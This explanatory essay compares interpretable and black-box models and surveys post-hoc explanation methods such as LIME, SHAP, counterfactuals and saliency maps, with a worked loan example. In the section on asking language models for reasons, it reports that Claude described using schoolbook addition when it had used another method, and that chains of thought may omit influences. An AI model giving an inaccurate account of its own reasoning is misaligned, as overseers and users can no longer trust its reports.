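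Noise makes such regions larger. The researchers use "noise" to mean that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. If 100 loan applicants have identical files and 70 of them will repay, no model can be wrong about fewer than 30, and approving everyone already achieves that minimum.

Semenova and colleagues trace how noise leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong about 10% of cases, the variance of its error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then reverses a fifth of the outcomes, the error rate rises to 26% and the variance to 0.19. The added variability makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new cases. Analysts notice the problem when they test on held-back data, and switch to a simpler family of models. A larger share of the models in that family perform nearly as well as its best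 one, so it is easier to find one that people can read.

The researchers confirmed the last step on 19 datasets. In another experiment, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of near-best decision trees rose on average. They concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these and not on tight mathematical bounds. A family of simple models can also contain many that perform nearly as well as its best one, while that best one is still worse than a complicated model. Only the test on held-back data can rule that out.

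When researchers write that a simple model is as accurate as a black box, they often mean that the difference is smaller than an amount they have decided to ignore. If this tolerance is one percentage point, a lender that decides a million applications could make up to 10,000 more mistakes with the simple model.

When the Rashomon set is large, two models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular applicant. A lender can then give her a faithful explanation of why its model refused her a loan, even though an equally accurate model would have approved it. Rudin, however, sees the variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy.

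### Benchmarks on tabular data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early survey by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a large public collection of datasets. How good that is depends on how many errors remain. Suppose that always guessing the most common outcome is wrong 40% of the time and the best black box is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model that achieves nine-tenths of the black box's improvement over guessing is wrong 13% of the time, so it makes 30% more mistakes than the black box.

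Credit scoring had a more direct test in 2018, when FICO (formerly Fair Isaac) ran a contest in explainable machine learning. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes and interpretable models performed equally well on the FICO data.

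The broadest comparison of additive models with other models is *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), by Sven Kruschel and colleagues. They tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, used far more data, with 137 datasets for predicting a number and 79 for predicting a yes or no. They tested 16 interpretable methods, counting twice the four that can do both tasks. Their results show how much performance depends on which interpretable model an analyst tries, but not how a black box would have done, because they compared the methods only with one another.

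The explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, ranked first at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no predictions, the boosting machine was slightly ahead and most of the others were hard to tell apart. A company that compares its black box only with linear regression may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. The study is also evidence against part of Rudin's reply to Breiman. A program that searches for the best small tree as a whole produced much smaller trees than the older step-by-step method, but the trees were slightly less accurate and the program took about 100 times as long.

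*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) did include black boxes. The table gives its results for the better of two simple models (logistic regression and a decision tree) and for XGBoost, a popular black box that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The scores balance missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Better simple model | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
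| Which bank customers will leave | 0.735 (tree) | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Who is a good credit risk | 0.701 (logistic regression) | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Who has a high income | 0.787 (tree) | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Which emails are spam | 0.921 (logistic regression) | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| How a car is rated | 0.932 (tree) | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Which type of forest grows on a site | 0.844 (tree) | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Which phase of a gesture a person is in | 0.448 (tree) | 0.638 | 0.190 |

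The gaps are smallest for the three tasks that concern people's finances and behaviour, and largest for the two that rely on physical measurements. This is roughly what the theory about noise predicts, although Elhadri and colleagues used only seven datasets and did not test additive models. The choice of simple model mattered even more than the choice between simple and complex. Logistic regression scored 0.358 on the car ratings, so an analyst who tried no other simple model would have seen a very large trade-off, but a decision tree almost removes it.

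Elhadri and colleagues also built a neural network and attached short rules to its internal quantities. It scored 0.634 on the gestures, almost level with XGBoost, and 0.878 on the forests. They call it fully interpretable, but an average decision about a forest uses 115 of those quantities, far more than the seven or so items a person can keep in mind. They also acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and do not always cover everything the network has learned. They therefore gave up some readability for part of the accuracy they recovered.

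The newest challengers are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables so that they can make predictions for a new one without further training. Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented the best-known example, TabPFN, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours. Later versions handle larger tables.

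This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's statement, also from 2025, that complex neural networks have not "made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't". But Hollmann and colleagues rescaled their scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0, which can make a tiny lead look large. No foundation model can predict the part of an outcome that is random given the inputs, but one may still find patterns in the rest that simpler models miss. Neither Billa nor Elhadri included a foundation model in their comparisons.

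### Images, text and language models

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the absence of noise. If a photograph contains a chair, the right answer is always "chair", so a complicated model has a great deal to learn. The inputs are also unsuited to a short formula, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nearly all the pixels change if the photographer moves the camera slightly.

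A network can still show part of its reasoning. Rudin's colleagues built image classifiers with an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of the training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and computes a weighted sum of the similarities. This sum is the model's actual calculation, not a later reconstruction of it. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But a deep network still computes each similarity, so a birdwatcher can see that the model matched two heads but not why it rated them as similar. This makes the model less readable than a three-rule list.

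Nobody has built a model that people can follow from input to output and that writes or answers questions nearly as well as a large language model.

Language also shows that noise is only part of the explanation. Rudin classes language as a non-noisy problem, which is reasonable when a question has one right answer. But a language model learns by predicting the next token, and "She ordered a" has hundreds of plausible continuations. That makes the task extremely noisy by Semenova and colleagues' definition, yet enormous models are much better at it than small ones. Text has so much structure, and there is so much text to learn from, that a complicated model keeps improving even though it can never predict every word.

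A decision does not need a black box just because a language model could make it. A lender that uses a language model to judge loan applications has to compare it with the best readable model, such as a points score, on predicting repayment. Other abilities, such as writing essays, are irrelevant. The lender could also use the language model only to extract facts from bank statements and leave the decision to a points score. Staff and applicants could then check the facts and follow the score, even though nobody could fully explain why the language model misread a statement.

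### Measuring explainability with people

All these comparisons measure accuracy on test data, but explainability is mostly assumed. For example, a short tree counts as readable and a forest does not. Billa and colleagues count the terms in a formula or the nodes in a tree. They compare these counts only within the same type of model, because there is no accepted way to decide whether a formula with ten terms is easier to understand than a tree with ten nodes.

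In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues studied the trade-off between accuracy and explainability by testing how well people understood models in two public-policy settings. They asked participants to anticipate a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they thought they understood it. Participants sometimes understood black boxes as well as they understood interpretable models. The researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also no general advantage for interpretable models. One reason they suggest is that more information about a model can confuse people.

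If people understand a readable model no better than a black box, an organisation that gives up accuracy for readability may gain nothing. But Bell and colleagues tested what people could work out about a model, and someone can guess a model's outputs correctly while being wrong about how it produces them. An auditor with a week to study a published rule list can also learn much more from it than a participant in an experiment can.

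A model's inputs may make it hard to understand. A five-line score doesn't help a patient who doesn't know what the five lines measure. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and the other about physical signs of smoking. They then picked the ten inputs most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best. They compared models built on these five with models that used the five most useful inputs, regardless of clarity. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they have not yet tested whether people find the resulting explanations easier to understand. Their volunteers were also not necessarily the people who would receive such explanations.

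### When the trade-off appears

A readable model is most likely to lose accuracy when the inputs nearly determine the answer through a complicated rule and there are enough examples to learn that rule. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, describes the extreme case, in which a complicated function produces the outcomes with no noise. Recognising letters is close to this case, but predicting who will repay a loan or commit another crime is far from it. Raw inputs such as pixels and sound also make a loss of accuracy more likely, because a readable model needs quantities that mean something to people.

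How much accuracy is lost also depends on how readable the model has to be. A lender that insists on five whole-number weights may lose accuracy that an additive model would have kept. If it accepts a model with 115 rules, it may lose no accuracy but gain little readability. Some of the apparent loss comes from too little effort, since good interpretable models can take much longer to train and may require someone who knows the field well.

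An organisation that claims a trade-off between explainability and accuracy can therefore measure it by fitting a good explainable model and a good black box to the same data and comparing their accuracy on new cases. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report the result. The test needs enough cases to separate a real difference from chance. If the two models disagree about a tenth of 1,000 test cases, chance will typically shift the difference in their accuracy by about one percentage point, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. With 100,000 cases, the typical shift is a tenth of a point. Whether a real one-point lead is worth having depends on how much harm the mistakes do and whether people would have caught some of them by reading the explainable model.

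## How are explanations produced after the fact?

A lender that keeps a black-box model still has to tell refused customers why it refused them, so it needs a post-hoc explanation. It could fit a simple model that approximates the black box for similar cases, estimate how much each input contributed to the output, or search for a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Developers of image models usually draw a heat map of the areas that most influenced the output, and users of language models often ask the model for its reasons.

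A hypothetical lender makes the methods easier to compare. Its model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. A reference applicant with ordinary income and little debt has a risk of 10%. Low income alone raises this to 14%, and high debt alone raises it to 16%. One applicant has both, which raises her risk to 40%, so the lender refuses her. Because the model has only two inputs, we can account for her risk exactly. Low income adds 4 percentage points to the reference risk, high debt adds 6, and the combination adds another 20. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, and explanation software has to leave out most of this detail.

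### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the best-known program for fitting a simple model around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, because it only needs to run the model and see the outputs. LIME makes altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from an email or greying out patches of a photograph. It then looks for a linear formula *g* that imitates the model *f* on these copies, by minimising

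Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all copies z. Copies that resemble the original get more weight, and the user limits how many factors the formula may contain. The points that the formula gives each factor are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who learns this knows the model will probably do badly on other texts, which the accuracy figure did not show.

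The loan example has only four possible copies, so the program can try them all. The table shows two linear formulas it might fit.

| Applicant | Lender's model | Formula with equal weights | Formula with most weight near the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, little debt | 10%, approved | 5% | −6.5% |
| Low income only | 14%, approved | 19% | 15.7% |
| High debt only | 16%, approved | 21% | 17.7% |
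| Both | 40%, refused | 35% | 39.8% |

The equally weighted formula starts at 5% and adds 14 points for low income and 16 for high debt. It is off by 5 points in all four cases and gets one decision wrong, refusing the applicant who has only high debt. No formula that only adds points can match all four cases, because the effect of low income depends on whether debt is also high.

In the last column, each changed fact cuts a copy's weight to a tenth. This formula gets every decision right and almost reproduces the customer's 40%, but it gives the reference applicant an impossible negative risk. It also attributes 22 points to low income instead of 14. The two columns use the same customer and model and differ only in the weighting.

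Changing the size of the neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted straight lines to a wavy curve around the same point, using a different range each time. Some lines sloped up and others sloped down. They compare this to a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing north is fine for a short trip, but on a long one the best road may start in another direction.

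The factors LIME uses also limit what it can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out patches cannot reveal that the model relies on the sepia colour, because the colour is everywhere. When there are too many possible copies to try, LIME picks some at random, so a second run may give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user the result.

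### Dividing the risk among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised these to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the inputs are the members, and the earnings are the difference between the customer's risk and some starting point.

The program changes the reference applicant into the customer one input at a time and records how much each step raises the risk. If income changes first, it adds 4 points and debt then adds 26. If debt changes first, it adds 6 and income then adds 24. The average over both orders is +14 for income and +16 for debt. With M inputs, the general formula for input i is

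φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the customer's values.

The two values add up to the 30 points that separate the customer from the reference applicant. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, this is the only way to divide the output that has this property and two others: an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

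But the Shapley values split those 20 points equally between income and debt, which hides that most of the risk comes from the combination. A customer who reads "low income: +14 points" may conclude that someone with only low income would have a risk of 24% and be refused, when the model gives that person 14% and approves the loan. She may also conclude that someone with only high debt has a risk of 26%, when it is 16%.

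The values also depend on the reference applicant. If that applicant has high debt and a risk of 16%, low income gets +24 and debt gets 0, because the customer also has high debt. Many programs use the average over a dataset instead. If the four kinds of applicant in the example are equally common, the average risk is 20%, and the customer's values become +9.5 for income and +10.5 for debt. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible case with the average output, and in this example no applicant has a risk of 20%.

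In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that people should choose the reference deliberately, to fit what they want to know. In one example, a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan company, would have refused a high-income borrower. When the reference was all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each contributed 0 points to the predicted risk of default. When it was accepted applicants only, each contributed 2 or 3 points. A refused borrower probably wants the second comparison, since the first includes many people who were also refused.

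Changing the reference can even reverse the direction of a factor's contribution. *Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) explained a single credit score by comparing the applicant with everyone, with people who had repaid and with people who had defaulted. The share of available credit the applicant was using pushed the prediction one way in the comparison with defaulters and the other way in the other two.

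Averaging over many references can hide an important input. When Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day got a value close to zero. It had the largest effect of any input in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative effects cancelled out.

Programmers must also decide how to represent an input that is left out, since most models cannot run with a blank. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways of doing this and finds that the results differ so much that the proof of a unique solution becomes meaningless.

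Merrick and Taly illustrate the problem with a model that recommends every man and no woman for a job as a furniture mover. One version of SHAP fills in missing facts about an applicant with values typical of people who share the known ones. All the good lifters in the data are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to know his sex. For a man who lifts well, this version therefore gives sex and lifting ability equal credit, although the model does not use lifting ability, and an auditor could easily miss the discrimination.

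Another version ignores the known facts when it fills the gap, and correctly gives lifting no credit. However, it has to run the model on women who lift well, and the data contains none. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that such unrealistic cases can also produce misleading values.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

Wachter and colleagues proposed telling a refused loan applicant, for example, that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She can use this without knowing how the model works, and the EU's Court of Justice has since favoured information of this kind.

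To find such a counterfactual, the program keeps the model fixed and looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output the applicant wants and d measures how far x′ is from her actual case x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The result should be the smallest change that achieves the desired output.

For the refused customer, two counterfactuals are true. With ordinary income her risk would have been 16%, and with little debt it would have been 14%, so either change would have brought approval. Unlike the Shapley values, the two counterfactuals together show that neither problem alone would have led to a refusal. But a customer who hears only about income may not realise that she could pay off some debt instead. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals.

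If the lender gives only the closest counterfactual, its choice depends on how it measures distance. Suppose the customer earns £24,000 and owes £15,000, and the model counts income below £30,000 as low and debt above £11,000 as high. She needs £6,000 more income or £4,000 less debt, so the change in debt is smaller in pounds. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that quantity typically varies between people. If this is £12,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, the distances are 0.5 and 0.8, so the change in income is now smaller.

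Their own experiment shows how an unsuitable distance measure can fail. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an unscaled distance, the program found that the model would have predicted an average result if the student had been white and had a grade average of 5.3, which is above the usual American scale. With the scaled distance, the student still had to be white, but the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 33.5.

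This is strong evidence that the model's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students never changed their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show race was irrelevant to their predictions. A counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on.

The search also treats inputs as if people could change them separately. A customer might raise her income by changing jobs, but if the model also uses time in the current job, the move could count against her. The lender may also replace the model before she applies again. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) adds that DiCE, a popular program that looks for several counterfactuals at once, is unstable because it starts from random points.

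With photographs, the same search often finds tiny, barely visible changes to many pixels. These changes reverse the output but explain nothing to a person looking at the two pictures.

### Heat maps for images

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a heat map, called a saliency map, that shows how much a very small change in each pixel would change the score for a label such as "dog". One backward pass through the network calculates the effect for every pixel. The map shows the size of each effect but not its direction, so a bright pixel may count for or against the label.

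A slope can be misleading because it describes only very small changes. In the loan example, one more pound of income would not lift the customer out of the low-income group, so the slope for income is zero, even though low income contributed to her refusal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the same problem in neural networks, where the output can level off once an input is large enough.

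Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. To try it on the loan model, we can replace the sudden steps with a smooth formula that gives the same four risks:

risk in % = 10 + 4i + 6d + 20id,

where i and d run from 0 (no problem) to 1 (the customer's situation). At the customer's position, the slopes are 24 for income and 26 for debt. They add up to more than her whole risk, because each includes the effect of the combination. Integrated gradients, starting from the reference applicant, give 14 and 16, the same as the Shapley values.

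Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always produce the same explanation. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's total slope by its difference from the baseline, so a pixel that is already black always gets a score of zero. If a network recognises a black cat by its dark fur, the map can miss that fur.

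Slope maps can also fail to distinguish between labels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a cat and a dog to show that detailed maps for the two animals can look almost identical. The method it introduces works instead with a late layer of the network, whose coarse grids record where visual patterns appear. It weights each grid by its effect on the chosen label, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map separates the cat from the dog, but it has only 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes. It also drops all evidence against the label, which a doctor trying to rule out a disease might need.

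All these maps show where something in the image affected the score, but not what it was. If a map lights up one corner of a chest X-ray, a radiologist has to guess whether the network responded to a shadow on the lung, the edge of a rib or a printed word.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can give an explanation in ordinary sentences, without extra software. It generates the explanation as it does any other text, one token at a time, from the prompt and what it has written so far. The network can reuse some internal results from earlier tokens, but nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes them accurately. For example, Claude said it had added numbers by the schoolbook method when it had used a different one.

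An explanation that the user requests after the answer cannot have affected it, whereas a chain of thought can, because it comes first and becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the answer. Even a chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

Suppose the lender gives the customer's application to a language model, which refuses it and adds, "The applicant's debt is too high." If the model behaves like the one in the example, this is true in that it would have approved the application with less debt. But the explanation leaves out income, which mattered just as much, and doesn't mention that applicants with the same debt and ordinary incomes get loans. The lender can check the claim by lowering the debt in the application and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the model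 still refuses, the explanation was wrong.

Language models can also explain the outputs of other models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) reviews methods that use them for this. A chatbot might turn the customer's Shapley values into a friendly paragraph, but the paragraph will be no better than the values and may not mention the reference applicant. If the chatbot is given only the application and the refusal, its explanation will be a guess. The customer may not be able to tell the two explanations apart, because both can sound equally confident.

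### Choosing which question to answer

These methods answer different questions, and the organisation that explains a decision usually chooses the question. Suppose the lender wants to play down the role of income. It can compare the customer with another low-income applicant and report that income contributed 0 points and debt 26. It can also mention only the counterfactual about debt. Both statements are true, so a customer who checked either one against the model would find nothing wrong.

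An explanation therefore needs to state the choices behind it. "Low income added 14 points to your risk" is incomplete without "compared with an applicant who has ordinary income and little debt". LIME explanations also need a stated comparison when the inputs are amounts. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) note in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that LIME then gives a slope, such as points per £1,000 of income, and someone must pick an income to compare with to turn that slope into a contribution.

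Stating the choices also helps when two explanations seem to conflict. Values of +14 and +24 for the same low income can both be right if they were calculated with different reference applicants. If the reference and all the other settings are the same, at least one of the values is wrong.

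## Do after-the-fact explanations describe what the model did?

An explanation method can be applied correctly and still mislead people about how a model reached its output. Rudin objects that people cannot trust an explanation that agrees with a black box only 90% of the time. This is too strict for some uses, but it also puts too much weight on agreement, since even a high rate may be weak evidence that the explanation describes what the model did.

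Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of applicants. The rule "everyone gets a loan" agrees with the model 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every refusal, and people want refusals explained.

Even perfect agreement does not show that an explanation has the right reasons. Imagine a model that scores the risk of reoffending from age alone, giving 9 to people aged 20 and 3 to people aged 40 or 60. In the available records, everyone in group B is 40, while half of group A is 20 and the other half is 60. An analyst who doesn't know how the model works fits a formula to its scores and gets

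score = 9 − 0.15 × age, plus 3 for members of group A.

This explanation matches every record exactly. It also implies that being in group A lowers a person's score by 3 points, although the model does not use group membership. A straight line cannot fit the model's sharp drop between 20 and 40, so the group term makes up the difference.

Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made a similar mistake with COMPAS. It fitted a linear formula to the scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that the model depended on race. Rudin says COMPAS seems not to be linear, and may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Anyone who can run a model can settle this by changing the group on one record. In the example, the formula predicts a change of 3 points, but the model's score stays the same. ProPublica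 could not run this test because COMPAS is secret.

Rudin's conclusion is too strict for people who study many cases at once. A developer who investigates ten suspected faults and finds one false alarm still has nine real faults to repair. Doctors also use tests with known error rates, and order a second test when a lot depends on the result. But researchers can measure those error rates by comparing the test with a more reliable one. Explanation methods rarely come with error rates, because there is usually no independent record of a black box's reasons to compare them with.

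### Heat maps of a scrambled network

Researchers can check whether an explanation depends on the model at all, even if they don't know the model's true reasons. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this check on heat maps of images. They replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that reflects its reasons should change too.

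Plain slope maps and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were random. Guided backpropagation, which calculates slopes but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture however much of the network was random, as did a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the model's layers. But it no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. A person looking at the two maps could easily miss this change.

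In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model, and its pictures closely resembled some of the heat maps. In a related example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog.

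*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original test depend on the images used. It describes networks trained to name only one of two objects in a picture, such as a digit and a shape. Both plain slopes and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. A method that fails the test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what the network did with them.

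### When methods disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against approval.

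The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings in multiple cases, meaning that inputs that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Most pairs agreed better on which five inputs were most important, partly because any two lists of five out of seven share at least three. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

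With photographs, how well the explanation methods agreed depended on whether they ranked patches of an image or single pixels. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient-based methods' rankings of single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. Plain slopes agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each slope by the input's value. But plain slopes and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with integrated gradients. As the loan example showed, an input can have a slope of zero and still make a large contribution.

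The people choosing between the methods did not usually reason this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. They were also asked how they resolve disagreements in their own work. In 86% of responses, they described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

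Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely on race or gender, but LIME and SHAP both gave innocuous-looking explanations for them. An auditor who suspects discrimination therefore has to examine the decisions about real people as well as the explanations.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

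A borrower who is refused a loan and learns that her low income added to her risk will probably conclude that earning more would reduce it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference may be no better than a guess.

Their theorem covers feature attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate contributions from each input, each input's value depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

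The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose an applicant earns £24,000 and has a 40% risk of default, while the reference applicant earns £40,000 and has a 10% risk. Completeness fixes the value for income at +30 points, the difference between the two risks, whatever the model predicts at other incomes. The risk could fall steadily between the two incomes in one model, but climb to 45% at £27,000 before falling in another. Both models would give the applicant the same explanation, although a £3,000 pay rise would lower her predicted risk in the first and raise it in the second.

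The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose somebody sees only the attributions and has to decide whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the output. Let *p* be the chance of a correct answer for whichever rising model gives the worst result, and *q* the same for falling models. Then

*p* + *q* ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves *p* = *q* = 0.5, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee anything better.

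The proof assumes that the input can take a continuous range of values and that some reference cases lie outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes a family of models flexible enough to behave in any way near the case being explained and to vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear formulas do not, and most attribution methods describe linear formulas correctly.

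Because *p* and *q* are worst cases, the theorem still allows attributions to work well for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions correctly predicted the direction of the effect and whether it would be large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

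These questions are about nearby changes, whereas a Shapley value describes how the case differs from the reference. The results are therefore evidence against a common use of SHAP, not against its arithmetic. That use occurs in serious work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it needs inputs with many possible values and a criterion is either applied or dropped. But the conclusion is still unsafe, because positive and negative effects can average out to zero.

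*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a group of inputs is correlated, separate values for each input cannot represent even some very simple functions. It proposes giving one value to the whole group instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether changing a watermark by up to 5% can move an X-ray model's output by more than 1%, and assume the output never changes faster than the input. If the watermark is a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs, with no false alarms. For ten pixels that may act together, they estimate that a detection rate of about 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method works best when someone already suspects a particular input.

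### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer provide the best quantitative defence of post-hoc explanations. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. They averaged SHAP values from many cases into one curve per input, showing, for example, how much each level of income typically adds to the prediction. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers up. They did the same with LIME and with partial dependence, which calculates the model's average output if everybody in the data had a given income.

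They fitted only the overall level, so the predictions could not be good unless the explanations were informative. When they shuffled the values along each curve, the predictions became worse than always predicting the model's average output.

The table shows two of their measures. The first is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the rebuilt model reproduces, averaged over 13 real datasets. The second is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC figures cover the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

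| Predictor | Variation in the black box reproduced | AUC for the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 80% | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 70% | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 54% | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the results count somewhat against Rudin's view. An organisation that keeps the black box gets a score of 0.917 instead of 0.900, and the SHAP curves show almost as much about the outcome as the additive model would have.

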